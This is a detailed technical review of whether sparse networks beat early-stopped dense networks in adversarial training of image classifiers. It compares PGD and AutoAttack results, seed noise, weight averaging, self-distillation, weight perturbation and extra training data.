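A sparse network does not reliably beat a dense one that is stopped early. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, dense and sparse networks are about equally robust when each is evaluated at its most robust checkpoint. On their main benchmark, the largest lead for a sparse network was 0.60 points, and under a stronger attack that network was slightly less robust than the dense one. The better argument for sparsity is that it gives similar robustness with far fewer weights, and sometimes better clean accuracy.

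### How early stopping picks a checkpoint

After each epoch, PGD perturbs the validation images to fool the current weights. If robust accuracy on these images is the highest so far, the training program saves a copy of the weights, and the last copy it saves is the finished model. PGD has to compute new perturbations every epoch because those that fool one set of weights may not fool the next.

Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18. The checkpoint they chose using 1,000 validation images had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set, which a fair evaluation doesn't allow, gave 46.7%, or about 20 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images.

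A thousand validation images should be enough to detect robust overfitting. At a robust accuracy near 53%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and robust overfitting usually lowers robust accuracy by several times that much. Much of the sampling error also cancels when comparing checkpoints, because they are all evaluated on the same images.

Early stopping is now routine. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), which compares defences against adversarial examples, uses PGD on validation images to decide when to stop training and runs AutoAttack only on the finished models. Yan and colleagues recommend early stopping even with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes fast progress early in adversarial training, because several of their Muon runs lost robustness later.

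Chen and colleagues also used validation images to pick each network's best checkpoint after the full training run, so their "best" results already include early stopping for both dense and sparse networks. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of validation criteria, distinguishes this from using the validation score to decide when to halt training. Halting saves training time, but a rule that halts too readily could end the run before epoch 100, when the first learning-rate cut brings a sharp improvement.

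### The best checkpoints compared

The table gives each network's robust accuracy, in percent, under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint. A dash marks a combination that Chen's group did not report.

| Network and dataset | Dense | Robust Bird, 80% | Flying Bird, 80% | Flying Bird+, from 80% | Flying Bird+, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.10 | 50.18 | 51.62 | 51.70 | 50.88 |
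| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 26.93 | 25.54 | 26.64 | 26.66 | 26.26 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20.84 | 19.58 | 20.34 | 20.36 | – |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 48.33 | 47.69 | 48.43 | 48.25 | 48.39 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 22.76 | 23.46 | 22.75 | 22.92 | 23.31 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 54.73 | – | 55.34 | 55.34 | 54.24 |

Flying Bird+ started at 80% sparsity beat the dense network in three comparisons and lost in the other three, with an average lead of 0.09 points. When started at 90%, it trailed by 0.15 points on average. Robust Bird did worse, trailing the dense network by 0.64 to 1.39 points in every comparison except VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

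Sparse networks compare much less favorably when only the dense network is stopped early. No sparse network's last checkpoint matched the dense network's best one in any of these settings. Flying Bird+ came closest, finishing 1.73 points short on Tiny-ImageNet.

VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 is the most favourable case for sparsity. Six of the seven fixed masks at 80% sparsity peaked above the dense network's 22.76%, with Ideal Gas Quotas the highest at 23.60%. All seven finished below the dense network, and their larger drops came partly from their higher peaks. With early stopping, most of them would have slightly outperformed the dense network.

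Some of the highest peak robust accuracies came from networks that were only slightly sparse. Starting from 40% sparsity, Flying Bird+ peaked at 49.13% with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and 27.35% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in both cases higher than the dense network and every sparser version. But sparsity this low barely reduced robust overfitting in either case, so the gains, if real, have some other cause.

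Rewiring looks more useful at the best checkpoint than it did at the last one. Averaged across ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on the two CIFAR datasets, Flying Bird's best checkpoint was 0.71 points more robust than the best checkpoint of a fixed Ideal Gas Quotas mask at 90% sparsity, but 0.18 points less robust at 80%. Rewiring may therefore let a network lose more weights before its peak robustness falls.

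The two identical Wide ResNet results of 55.34% are probably not independent. Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ also had the same clean accuracy at that checkpoint, 83.76%. Flying Bird+ works the same way as Flying Bird until a set point in training, after which it can change the network's size. If both runs used the same random seed and peaked before that point, they reached the same network, and the same result is listed twice.

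### AutoAttack changes the order

PGD-20 can miss perturbations that would fool the network, so the network's accuracy under PGD-20 is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives a tighter limit by combining four attacks, listed in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023). Two are improved versions of PGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and Square searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

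The results below are for a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint, in percent, and the sparse networks have 80% sparsity.

| Network | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10 | 47.41 | 26.93 | 23.16 |
| Robust Bird | 50.18 | 45.90 | 25.54 | 21.29 |
| Flying Bird | 51.62 | 47.55 | 26.64 | 22.74 |
| Flying Bird+ | 51.70 | 47.06 | 26.66 | 22.90 |

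On CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ had 0.60 points higher robust accuracy than the dense network under PGD-20, but 0.35 points lower under AutoAttack. Flying Bird still led the dense network under AutoAttack by 0.14 points, or 14 images. On CIFAR-100, the dense network was the most robust under both attacks.

The order can change because the stronger attack does not take the same number of images from every network:

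$$A_{\text{AutoAttack}} \approx A_{\text{PGD}} - B$$

$B$ is the share of images classified correctly under PGD-20 but not under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it was 3.69 points for the dense network and 4.64 for Flying Bird+. This 0.95-point difference is larger than Flying Bird+'s lead under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, $B$ was almost the same for both networks, so sparsity doesn't seem to make PGD-20 consistently overestimate robustness.

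*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a more extreme case. Adding one kind of penalty to TRADES raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 50.83% to 53.58%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 46.32% to 43.25%. The network's average confidence on clean images was also unusually low, at 0.37, and the paper conjectures that this made it vulnerable to AutoAttack. Sparse networks fit their training images less closely, so they may be less confident too, but Chen's group do not report confidence.

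Chen's group also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances keeping the perturbation small against causing a wrong answer. A constant sets the weight given to the wrong answer, and the attack normally searches for a good value. Chen and colleagues tried only 0.1. The dense network's best checkpoint kept 75.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.83% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.00% and 45.86% for Flying Bird+. *Consistency Regularization* used a version of the attack that takes the full 8/255 allowance, and it cut a similar dense network's accuracy to 50.66%. Because Chen's version left about three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, its results are weak evidence of which network is more robust.

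### Checking for misleading gradients

PGD depends on the network's gradients to find a harmful perturbation. Some defences have appeared robust only because their gradients were misleading, a problem known as obfuscated gradients or gradient masking. Such a network still has adversarial examples close to its inputs, but PGD cannot find them.

One way to check a direct attack on a network is to create perturbations on a second network and test them on the first. If they fool the first network more often than the direct attack does, something is wrong with that attack. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. Against transferred perturbations on CIFAR-10, the dense network's best checkpoint had 79.68% accuracy and Flying Bird+ had 79.47%, both far above their accuracy under PGD-20.

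This test was easy to pass, though. The dense network's clean accuracy was 81.15%, so the transferred perturbations caused fewer than 150 additional errors. It's also unclear what kind of network produced them, since it is described as robust in the paper's text but non-robust in the table's caption. When *Consistency Regularization* transferred perturbations from a robust Wide ResNet, a dense network's accuracy fell from about 84% on clean images to 68.25%.

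The reverse test is more informative. Chen's group made perturbations on each of their networks and applied them to a separate robust network. Perturbations from a sparse network with misleading gradients should transfer poorly, but those from the best checkpoint of Flying Bird+ reduced the separate network's accuracy to 70.43%, almost the same as those from the dense network (70.48%). At the last checkpoint, perturbations from Flying Bird+ reduced accuracy to 76.00%, compared with 79.85% for those from the dense network.

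AutoAttack gives further reassurance because it includes Square, an attack that needs no gradients. If PGD had been failing badly on the sparse networks, their accuracy should have collapsed under AutoAttack, but it fell by only four or five points. The sparse networks on CIFAR-10 are therefore almost certainly as robust as they appear, to within those few points. But this check can detect only large errors, so it can't settle whether a sparse network beats a dense one stopped early when the two differ by half a point.

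### How much is 0.6 points?

On 10,000 test images, 0.6 points is 60 images. How convincing that is depends on how often the two networks disagree. Suppose $b$ images survive the attack only with the sparse network and $c$ only with the dense one. When $b$ and $c$ are similar, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. If the networks disagree on 1,000 images, a lead of 60 means that $b = 530$ and $c = 470$. The standard error is then 0.32 points, and the lead is 1.9 standard errors. If they disagree on 2,000 images, it is only 1.3. Chen's group don't report the number of disagreements.

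This calculation covers only the choice of test images. Training the same network again with a different random seed also changes its accuracy, and other groups have measured by how much:

- In five runs of dense adversarial training on CIFAR-10, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* found robust accuracies from 52.28% to 52.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points.
- *Consistency Regularization* found a standard deviation of 0.25 points under PGD-20 at the last checkpoint, also over five runs.
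- *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports only 0.06 to 0.07 points for two other training methods, over three runs each.
- *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports 0.61 points for a variant of PGD training, over four runs.

The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does. If both methods are equally noisy, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. A standard deviation of 0.18 per run gives 0.26 for the difference, so a lead of 0.60 would be fairly unusual by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.61 per run, a lead of that size would be quite ordinary.

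Chen's own tables suggest that the noise is towards the high end of the range. One Flying Bird+ run in the update-frequency test should have matched the 51.70% result but peaked at 51.19%, which would cut the lead over the dense network to 0.09 points. The two Robust Bird results at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100 differ even more at the best checkpoint (25.83% and 24.65%) than at the last. Undocumented differences in the settings might explain either discrepancy, but the small leads would be no easier to trust.

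The 0.60 difference is also the largest of many. In their main comparisons on CIFAR-10, Chen's group trained 30 sparse versions of ResNet-18 across all methods and sparsity levels. Seven had higher peak robustness than the dense network, none of them at 90% sparsity or more. Even if moderate sparsity had no effect on peak robustness, the best of so many networks would probably beat a single dense run.

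A seed's advantage may also not carry over to new images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jordan in ordinary training, in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second. Repeating the dense and Flying Bird+ runs with five seeds each would be a simple way to check whether the lead is real.

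Even if the lead of 0.60 points is real, a little tuning can improve a dense network by at least as much. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate used after the first cut from 0.01 to 0.006, the best robust error of their ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% to 46.0%. They chose this setting from a dozen or so by its test error, so this gain is probably somewhat exaggerated too. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification*, an early-stopped dense ResNet-18 reached 48.81% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, higher than any ResNet-18 for which Chen's group report AutoAttack results. Training details differ between the two papers, so this doesn't rank the methods, but it suggests that the dense baseline had room to improve.

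### What a sparse network still offers

A tie can still favour the sparse network because it has far fewer weights. Flying Bird at 90% sparsity reached 50.97% on CIFAR-10, 0.13 points below the dense network. A small dense network with as many weights as the sparse one reached only 46.81%. The sparse network is therefore the better choice when a robust network with about a million weights is needed.

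Sparsity may be even more useful on a wide network. A Wide ResNet trained with Flying Bird at 90% sparsity reached a best robust accuracy of 54.27%, compared with 51.10% for a dense ResNet-18, which has more than twice as many weights. The sparse Wide ResNet may still require more computation per image.

The saving in weights from Flying Bird+ is less certain when training is stopped early, because the reported operation counts are probably for the network at the end of training, and an earlier checkpoint could be larger.

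Another argument for sparsity is that it could allow higher clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary images. Early stopping on robust accuracy often picks a checkpoint whose clean accuracy is still rising. A sparse network that loses little robustness late in training could be trained to the end instead. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18, in percent.

| Network and checkpoint | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, robust |
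|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, best | 81.15 | 51.10 | 52.03 | 26.93 | 43.57 | 20.84 |
| Dense, last | 83.38 | 43.61 | 53.91 | 19.62 | 46.64 | 15.76 |
| Flying Bird+ from 80%, best | 80.74 | 51.70 | 52.29 | 26.66 | 45.67 | 20.36 |
| Flying Bird+ from 80%, last | 83.16 | 47.51 | 55.23 | 23.37 | 46.73 | 19.11 |

On CIFAR-10, training the dense network to the end instead of stopping early raises clean accuracy by 2.23 points but lowers robustness by 7.49, a poor trade-off. Switching from the early-stopped dense network to the last checkpoint of Flying Bird+ raises clean accuracy by 2.01 points and lowers robustness by 3.59. Starting Flying Bird+ from 90% sparsity shrinks the gain to 1.50 points and the loss to 1.83. On Tiny-ImageNet, the switch to Flying Bird+ raises clean accuracy by 3.16 points and lowers robustness by 1.73, which many users might accept.

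But on Tiny-ImageNet, early stopping already gives the sparse network most of that benefit. The best checkpoint of Flying Bird+ has 2.10 points more clean accuracy than the dense network's best and is only 0.48 points less robust. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* suggests a reason, based on its own method for reducing robust overfitting. When robustness falls less late in training, the best checkpoint tends to come later, so clean accuracy has more time to improve.

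Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint also depends on which epoch happens to score best on the validation images. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, Flying Bird had 1.44 points less clean accuracy than the fixed Ideal Gas Quotas mask at the best checkpoint, but 1.09 points more at the last. A fairer test would also let the dense network trade robustness for clean accuracy, for example by varying the balance between them in TRADES, and compare the sparse and dense networks at equal clean accuracy.

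Sparsity might also help when early stopping is impractical, but that isn't a reason to use Flying Bird+. Its rules for resizing the network already use robust validation results from every epoch, so saving the best checkpoint would take almost no extra work.

Plain Flying Bird and the fixed masks don't need validation images. This matters little with a full-sized dataset, since 1,000 images are only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With 5,000 training images, the same validation set would take a fifth of them, and a method that can safely train to the end on all the data might do better. Xiao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained on half of the images, but they compared only the last checkpoints. An early-stopped dense network might have done just as well, even with some of its training images set aside for validation.

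## Does the gain survive weight averaging, other regularizers and more data?

Most of the gain from sparsity probably does not survive these additions. Weight averaging, self-distillation and adversarial weight perturbation all make a dense network more robust at its best checkpoint, while sparsity mostly does not. The best combinations of these methods also remove nearly all of the drop in robustness late in training, and enough extra training images can remove it completely. Chen and colleagues report that Flying Bird+ adds robustness on top of other remedies, but they show this in a single figure and don't state the size of the gain.

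### How far back a weight average reaches

An exponential moving average of the weights applies the update $\bar{w} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{w} + (1-\tau)\,w$ after every training step. After $t$ steps, this gives

$$\bar{w}_t = (1-\tau)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\tau^k\, w_{t-k} + \tau^t\,\bar{w}_0$$

so weights from $k$ steps ago have a share of $(1-\tau)\tau^k$, and everything at least $k$ steps old has a combined share of $\tau^k$.

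In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues average weights with $\tau = 0.999$, so half of the average comes from the last 693 steps and 95% from the last 3,000. They train a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in batches of 512. An epoch is about 96 steps, so 3,000 steps is about 31 epochs. Training lasts 400 epochs, with one learning-rate cut two-thirds of the way through. The last third is about 12,800 steps, so by the end of training only about three millionths of the average ($0.999^{12{,}800}$) dates from before the cut.

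A moving average can't preserve the robust weights from early in training. Rebuffi and colleagues found that averaging helped, but the averaged network still lost robustness after the learning rate was cut, though more slowly. They cite a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues, which found that averaging makes the result less sensitive to when training stops.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, tried different averaging settings in a recipe that also includes distillation. They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 80 and 120. With $\tau = 0.999$, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.01% to 48.01% when averaging began at the start of training, and from 49.00% to 48.04% when it began at epoch 80. The starting point made almost no difference because, with batches of 128, the last eight epochs contribute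 95% of the final average.

The same recipe with its original form of SWA, starting at epoch 80, lost only 0.09 points. That version probably averages all the collected weights equally, as Izmailov's original method does. If so, half of the final average would come from before epoch 120, when the network had overfitted less. Dong and colleagues warn that the starting epoch and the decay rate may both matter, but in their results the starting epoch of a moving average made no difference.

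Even a very short weight average can help. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* uses $\tau = 0.995$ with batches of 128, so half of the average comes from about the last third of an epoch. This still raised a ResNet-18's best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.81% to 49.93%. An average that short keeps almost no old weights, so the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from smoothing out the noise of individual updates.

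Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, load the averaged weights back into the network after every epoch and continue training from them. They do this because a perturbation works best against the network it was computed for. Reloading the average keeps the training attack aimed at a network close to the one people will eventually use.

### Softer labels

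Distillation trains a student network to match the class probabilities that a teacher network predicts. In self-distillation, the two networks have the same architecture. Several of the researchers behind the sparse methods had already applied self-distillation to robust overfitting. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined it with SWA. Self-distillation smooths the network's outputs, and SWA smooths its weights.

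Softer labels could help if robust overfitting comes partly from label noise, because they don't assign a perturbed image entirely to its original class. To test the label-noise explanation, Dong and colleagues perturbed a fixed set of 5,000 training images once, then trained a network on them without further attacks. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbations were large, but not when the images were unperturbed or had even very strong random noise. The mismatch between image and label therefore seems to be enough to cause overfitting, even without an attack that changes as the network trains.

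The soft label combines the teacher's prediction with the original label:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\, p_T(x') + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

Here $x'$ is the perturbed image, $y$ gives the correct class a probability of one, and $p_T$ is the teacher's prediction at temperature $T$. A temperature above one makes the predicted probabilities more even. Suppose that for a perturbed image of a cat, $p_T$ is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% everything else. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the new label is 68% cat, 24% dog and 8% everything else.

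How much smoothening helps depends heavily on its settings. Without weight averaging, Dong's group measured a fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 48.76% to 46.33% using the 2021 recipe's values, $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. They then chose $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, which gave the lowest loss on perturbed validation images, and accuracy fell only from 49.05% to 48.80%. In plain adversarial training, it fell from 47.35% to 41.42%.

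The full smoothening recipe adds stochastic weight averaging and another teacher trained on unperturbed images. In Dong's experiments, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 49.98% and finished at 49.89%. On SVHN, it fell 1.42 points from its peak, which was barely higher than that of plain adversarial training.

This approach requires training a teacher first. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* avoids this by using a moving average of the student as the teacher. Since the average is a poor teacher at first, the method starts with a high temperature and a lower $\lambda$, then gradually relies on the teacher more. It also lowers $\lambda$ for any image the teacher misclassifies. The method raised the best AutoAttack accuracy to 50.38% and reduced the drop from 5.62 to 3.20 points, which is still more overfitting than with Dong's tuned version.

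### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its own weights. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, describe the objective, which in simplified notation is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\xi\|\le\gamma} R(\theta+\xi)$$

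where $R$ is the adversarial training loss, $\xi$ is a change to the weights and $\gamma$ limits its size. The loss already includes a search for the worst perturbation of each image, so AWP adds a search over the weights. This takes at least one more gradient computation per batch. Training with PGD-10 already needs eleven (ten for the attack and one for the update), so the extra cost can be as low as about 9%.

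The table shows how many percentage points these remedies added to a dense network's AutoAttack accuracy, compared with plain adversarial training, in the experiments of *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification*. All the networks used early stopping. "Self-distillation" means that paper's own method, and the Wide ResNet is a WideResNet-34-10.

| Added to plain adversarial training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, Tiny-ImageNet |
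|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.85 | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| Self-distillation | 1.57 | 1.92 | 1.40 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Averaging and self-distillation | 2.04 | 2.56 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.25 |
| Averaging and AWP | 1.91 | 2.41 | 1.52 | 2.89 | 2.28 | 2.46 |
| All three | 2.37 | 3.55 | 2.06 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 2.57 |

In all six settings, weight averaging and self-distillation together gave only 66% to 82% of the sum of their separate gains. The overlap is clearest on the Wide ResNet with CIFAR-10, where self-distillation added 1.13 points to plain adversarial training but only 0.13 to a network that already used averaging. AWP kept more of its benefit when combined with weight averaging, adding between 0.28 and 1.09 points.

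Sparsity could overlap with these remedies in the same way. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz (2021) found that the robust loss becomes less flat around the weights as a network overfits, and that early stopping, AWP and extra unlabelled images are all associated with flatter solutions. Chen and colleagues say Flying Bird+ also flattens the loss surface. If Flying Bird+ works because of this flatness, which is doubtful, it would partly duplicate the other remedies.

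Combining weight averaging with AWP also raised clean accuracy in all six settings, by 0.39 to 4.24 points. This weakens the case for using sparsity to improve clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the combination added 2.74 points of clean accuracy and 1.52 points of robust accuracy. Flying Bird+, starting from 80% sparsity, added 2.10 points of clean accuracy at its best checkpoint and lost 0.48 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20.

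### Dense remedies beside sparse networks

The next table compares the sparse networks with the remedies for dense networks for which both the best and last checkpoints are available. All results are for a ResNet-18 or a close variant on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The three research groups trained their networks somewhat differently, so each set of rows starts with that group's plain dense network. Gains are relative to that network at the same stage of training.

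| Training recipe | Best (%) | Last (%) | Drop | Gain at best | Gain at last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dense, sparse experiments | 47.41 | 41.59 | 5.82 | – | – |
| Robust Bird, 80% | 45.90 | 42.45 | 3.45 | −1.51 | 0.86 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 47.55 | 43.57 | 3.98 | 0.14 | 1.98 |
| Flying Bird+, from 80% | 47.06 | 44.09 | 2.97 | −0.35 | 2.50 |
| Plain dense, moving-average teacher experiments | 48.81 | 43.19 | 5.62 | – | – |
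| Dense, moving-average teacher | 50.38 | 47.18 | 3.20 | 1.57 | 3.99 |
| Plain dense, pretrained teacher experiments | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 | – | – |
| Dense, tuned self-distillation | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 | 1.70 | 7.38 |
| Dense, two teachers and SWA | 49.98 | 49.89 | 0.09 | 2.63 | 8.47 |

(Chen and colleagues print a drop of 3.17 for Flying Bird+, but their two accuracies differ by 2.97.)

The dense remedies did better at both checkpoints. Even at the last checkpoint, where sparsity looks best, Flying Bird+ gained 2.50 points, while the dense remedies gained 3.99 to 8.47. Two teachers and SWA also left the dense network more robust at the last checkpoint than any of these sparse networks was at its best.

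This comparison is a little unfair to sparsity, because Chen's group ran AutoAttack only on networks at 80% sparsity. Flying Bird+ lost less robustness when it started at 90%, peaking at 50.88% under PGD-20 and finishing at 49.27%. The closest dense comparison is from Dong and colleagues, who used 1,000-step PGD. Their plain dense network peaked at 50.64% and finished at 43.00%, slightly below the corresponding network of Chen's group. With tuned self-distillation, it peaked at 52.05% and finished at 51.71%, 2.44 points above the sparse network's final robustness despite the longer attack.

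Self-distillation also worked on WideResNet-34-10, the architecture Chen and colleagues used, where sparsity had failed. In tests by Dong's group, tuned self-distillation cut the drop from 6.25 to 0.46 points under AutoAttack and raised the best accuracy from 52.29% to 54.17%. In every sparse version of this architecture, the drop stayed at seven points or more under PGD-20. On VGG-19, a deeper relative of the VGG-16 on which sparsity had mixed results, self-distillation cut the drop from 3.09 to 0.03 points.

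### Adding Flying Bird+ to other remedies

Adding sparsity can improve a dense remedy even when that remedy beats sparsity on its own. Chen and colleagues added Flying Bird+ to existing remedies, including distillation and SWA, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They report extra robustness and conclude that the methods are complementary. In their abstract, they claim that such combinations set a new state of the art.

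The experiment is hard to evaluate because its description omits the attack, the checkpoint and the sparsity, and none of the paper's tables repeat the results. The checkpoint matters most. At the last checkpoint, Flying Bird+ might look complementary only because it removes overfitting that the other remedy left behind, which early stopping would have avoided with almost no extra work. A gain at the best checkpoint would be stronger evidence that the two methods are complementary.

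The choice of attack also matters. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* notes that very smooth labels can make gradients misleading. PGD may then overestimate robustness. Flying Bird+'s small lead over the plain dense network had already disappeared under AutoAttack. A convincing test would run AutoAttack on the best and last checkpoints of dense and sparse networks trained with the same remedies. It would also include a sparse network with a fixed mask and a small dense network, to show whether rewiring contributes anything.

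The claim by Chen's group to state-of-the-art results can only apply to small networks. The highest PGD-20 accuracy in their tables is 55.34%, for a Wide ResNet. Rebuffi and colleagues had already reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2021 without external images, under a combination of attacks at least as demanding as AutoAttack.

SWA can also undo some of Flying Bird+'s sparsity, because the mask changes while the weights are being averaged. An equal-weight average from epoch 100 to epoch 200 would span about 17 mask updates. It would have a nonzero value wherever any of those masks had a connection, so the averaged network would be less sparse than any network that went into it. Applying the final mask would restore the sparsity but discard the averaged weights outside that mask. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

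There is a good argument on the other side. Rebuffi and colleagues propose that weight averaging helps most when the network stays about equally robust from one set of weights to the next, because the average then acts like an ensemble of good networks. Their evidence comes from three ways of altering the training images:

- MixUp blends two whole images.
- Cutout blanks out a patch of the image.
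- CutMix replaces a patch with part of another image.

Without weight averaging, MixUp's best robust accuracy was well below that of ordinary random cropping, but its accuracy did not drop late in training. With averaging, MixUp beat the averaged random-cropping baseline by 0.91 points. CutMix matched the peak of random cropping without averaging and did not overfit, and with averaging it beat the same baseline by 3.06 points. Cutout still overfitted and benefited less from averaging.

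By this reasoning, a very sparse network should be a good candidate for averaging. Flying Bird+, starting from 90% sparsity, peaked only 0.22 points below the dense network on CIFAR-10 and lost 1.61 points afterwards, which looks rather like the result with CutMix before averaging. If Rebuffi's explanation carries over, averaging would help this network more than it helps a plain dense one. The sparse network would still have to outperform a dense network with both CutMix and averaging, which is a much stronger baseline than any dense network in the tables of Chen's group.

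### More training images

Extra images deal with overfitting more directly. Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 model-labeled images from a large public collection to the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust overfitting disappeared on their Wide ResNet, even without weight averaging. Averaging then raised robust accuracy further, so it can help even when there is no overfitting to remove.

A simple identity shows why this leaves less for sparsity to do. For a sparse network $s$ and a dense network $d$,

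$$A_s^{\text{last}} - A_d^{\text{last}} = \big(A_s^{\text{best}} - A_d^{\text{best}}\big) + \big(\text{drop}_d - \text{drop}_s\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Flying Bird+ from 90% sparsity was 0.22 points below the dense network at the best checkpoint, but it dropped 5.88 points less afterward and so finished 5.66 points ahead. If extra data bring the dense network's drop to zero, a sparse network can no longer gain ground by dropping less. It would then need a higher peak to finish ahead, and the sparse networks of Chen's group had about the same peaks as the dense ones.

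With more data, the sparse network's peak robust accuracy might even fall below the dense network's. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, or roughly 220 for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At 90% sparsity it has 22 per image. Adding 500,000 images gives the dense network a similar ratio, 20 per image, without removing any weights. If sparsity works mainly by making memorisation harder, the extra images already have that effect. A network with both would have only two weights per image and might struggle to fit even the useful patterns.

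This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues used no external data. The number of weights per image is also only a rough guide. The Wide ResNet that Rebuffi's group used has 36 million weights, or about 65 per image after the extra data, and it did not overfit. A WideResNet-34-10 at 90% sparsity has about 92 per image and still lost more than seven points. Unlike a mask, which can only limit what the network learns, new images add information.

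More data can also come from a model trained to generate images that resemble the originals. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification* adds a million such images to CIFAR-100. The table shows a dense network's AutoAttack accuracy, in percent, as its training recipe improves.

| Dense recipe, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, stopped early | 24.95 | 28.45 |
| With averaging and AWP | 27.36 | 30.73 |
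| With averaging, AWP and self-distillation | 28.50 | 31.60 |
| The same, with generated images | 29.59 | 32.19 |

For comparison, Chen's group reached 22.90% with a ResNet-18 trained with Flying Bird+ from 80% sparsity, and 23.16% with a dense one. The two labs' plain dense networks differ by only about 1.8 points, so differences between the labs explain little of the gap between the sparse network's 22.90% and 29.59%. The generated images added only 1.09 points on ResNet-18 and 0.59 on the Wide ResNet, probably because the other remedies had already removed much of the overfitting.

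### Larger networks and recent results

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) compares several very robust dense networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The table gives their AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each network's name includes its depth, then its width.

| Dense network | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, Chen and Lee, 2021 | 56.94 |
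| WideResNet-28-10, Gowal's group, 2021 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi's group, 2021 | 64.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson's group, 2024 | 73.71 |

The largest network is the most robust, by 9.51 points, but size alone doesn't explain these results because the networks also differ in their training methods and data. The WideResNet-28-10 is smaller than the WideResNet-34-10 but 6.44 points more robust, most likely because it trained on generated images. Size and data may work together, since a larger network can use its extra capacity when it has enough training images.

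The closest sparse result is Flying Bird's 55.34% under PGD-20 on a WideResNet-34-10. The ResNet-18 results suggest that this would fall to about 51% under AutoAttack. A dense WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra data reached 55.01% under AutoAttack with weight averaging and AWP, and 55.26% with self-distillation added.

Large robust networks can also serve as teachers for small ones. Lee and Chung distilled each of the four networks in the table into a dense ResNet-18. With the WideResNet-34-10 as its teacher, the student reached 52.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.66 points above the best sparse ResNet-18 for which Chen and colleagues report AutoAttack results. Its accuracy under PGD-20 fell only 0.15 points late in training. But distillation requires a much larger network that has already been trained, so the total training compute is not comparable.

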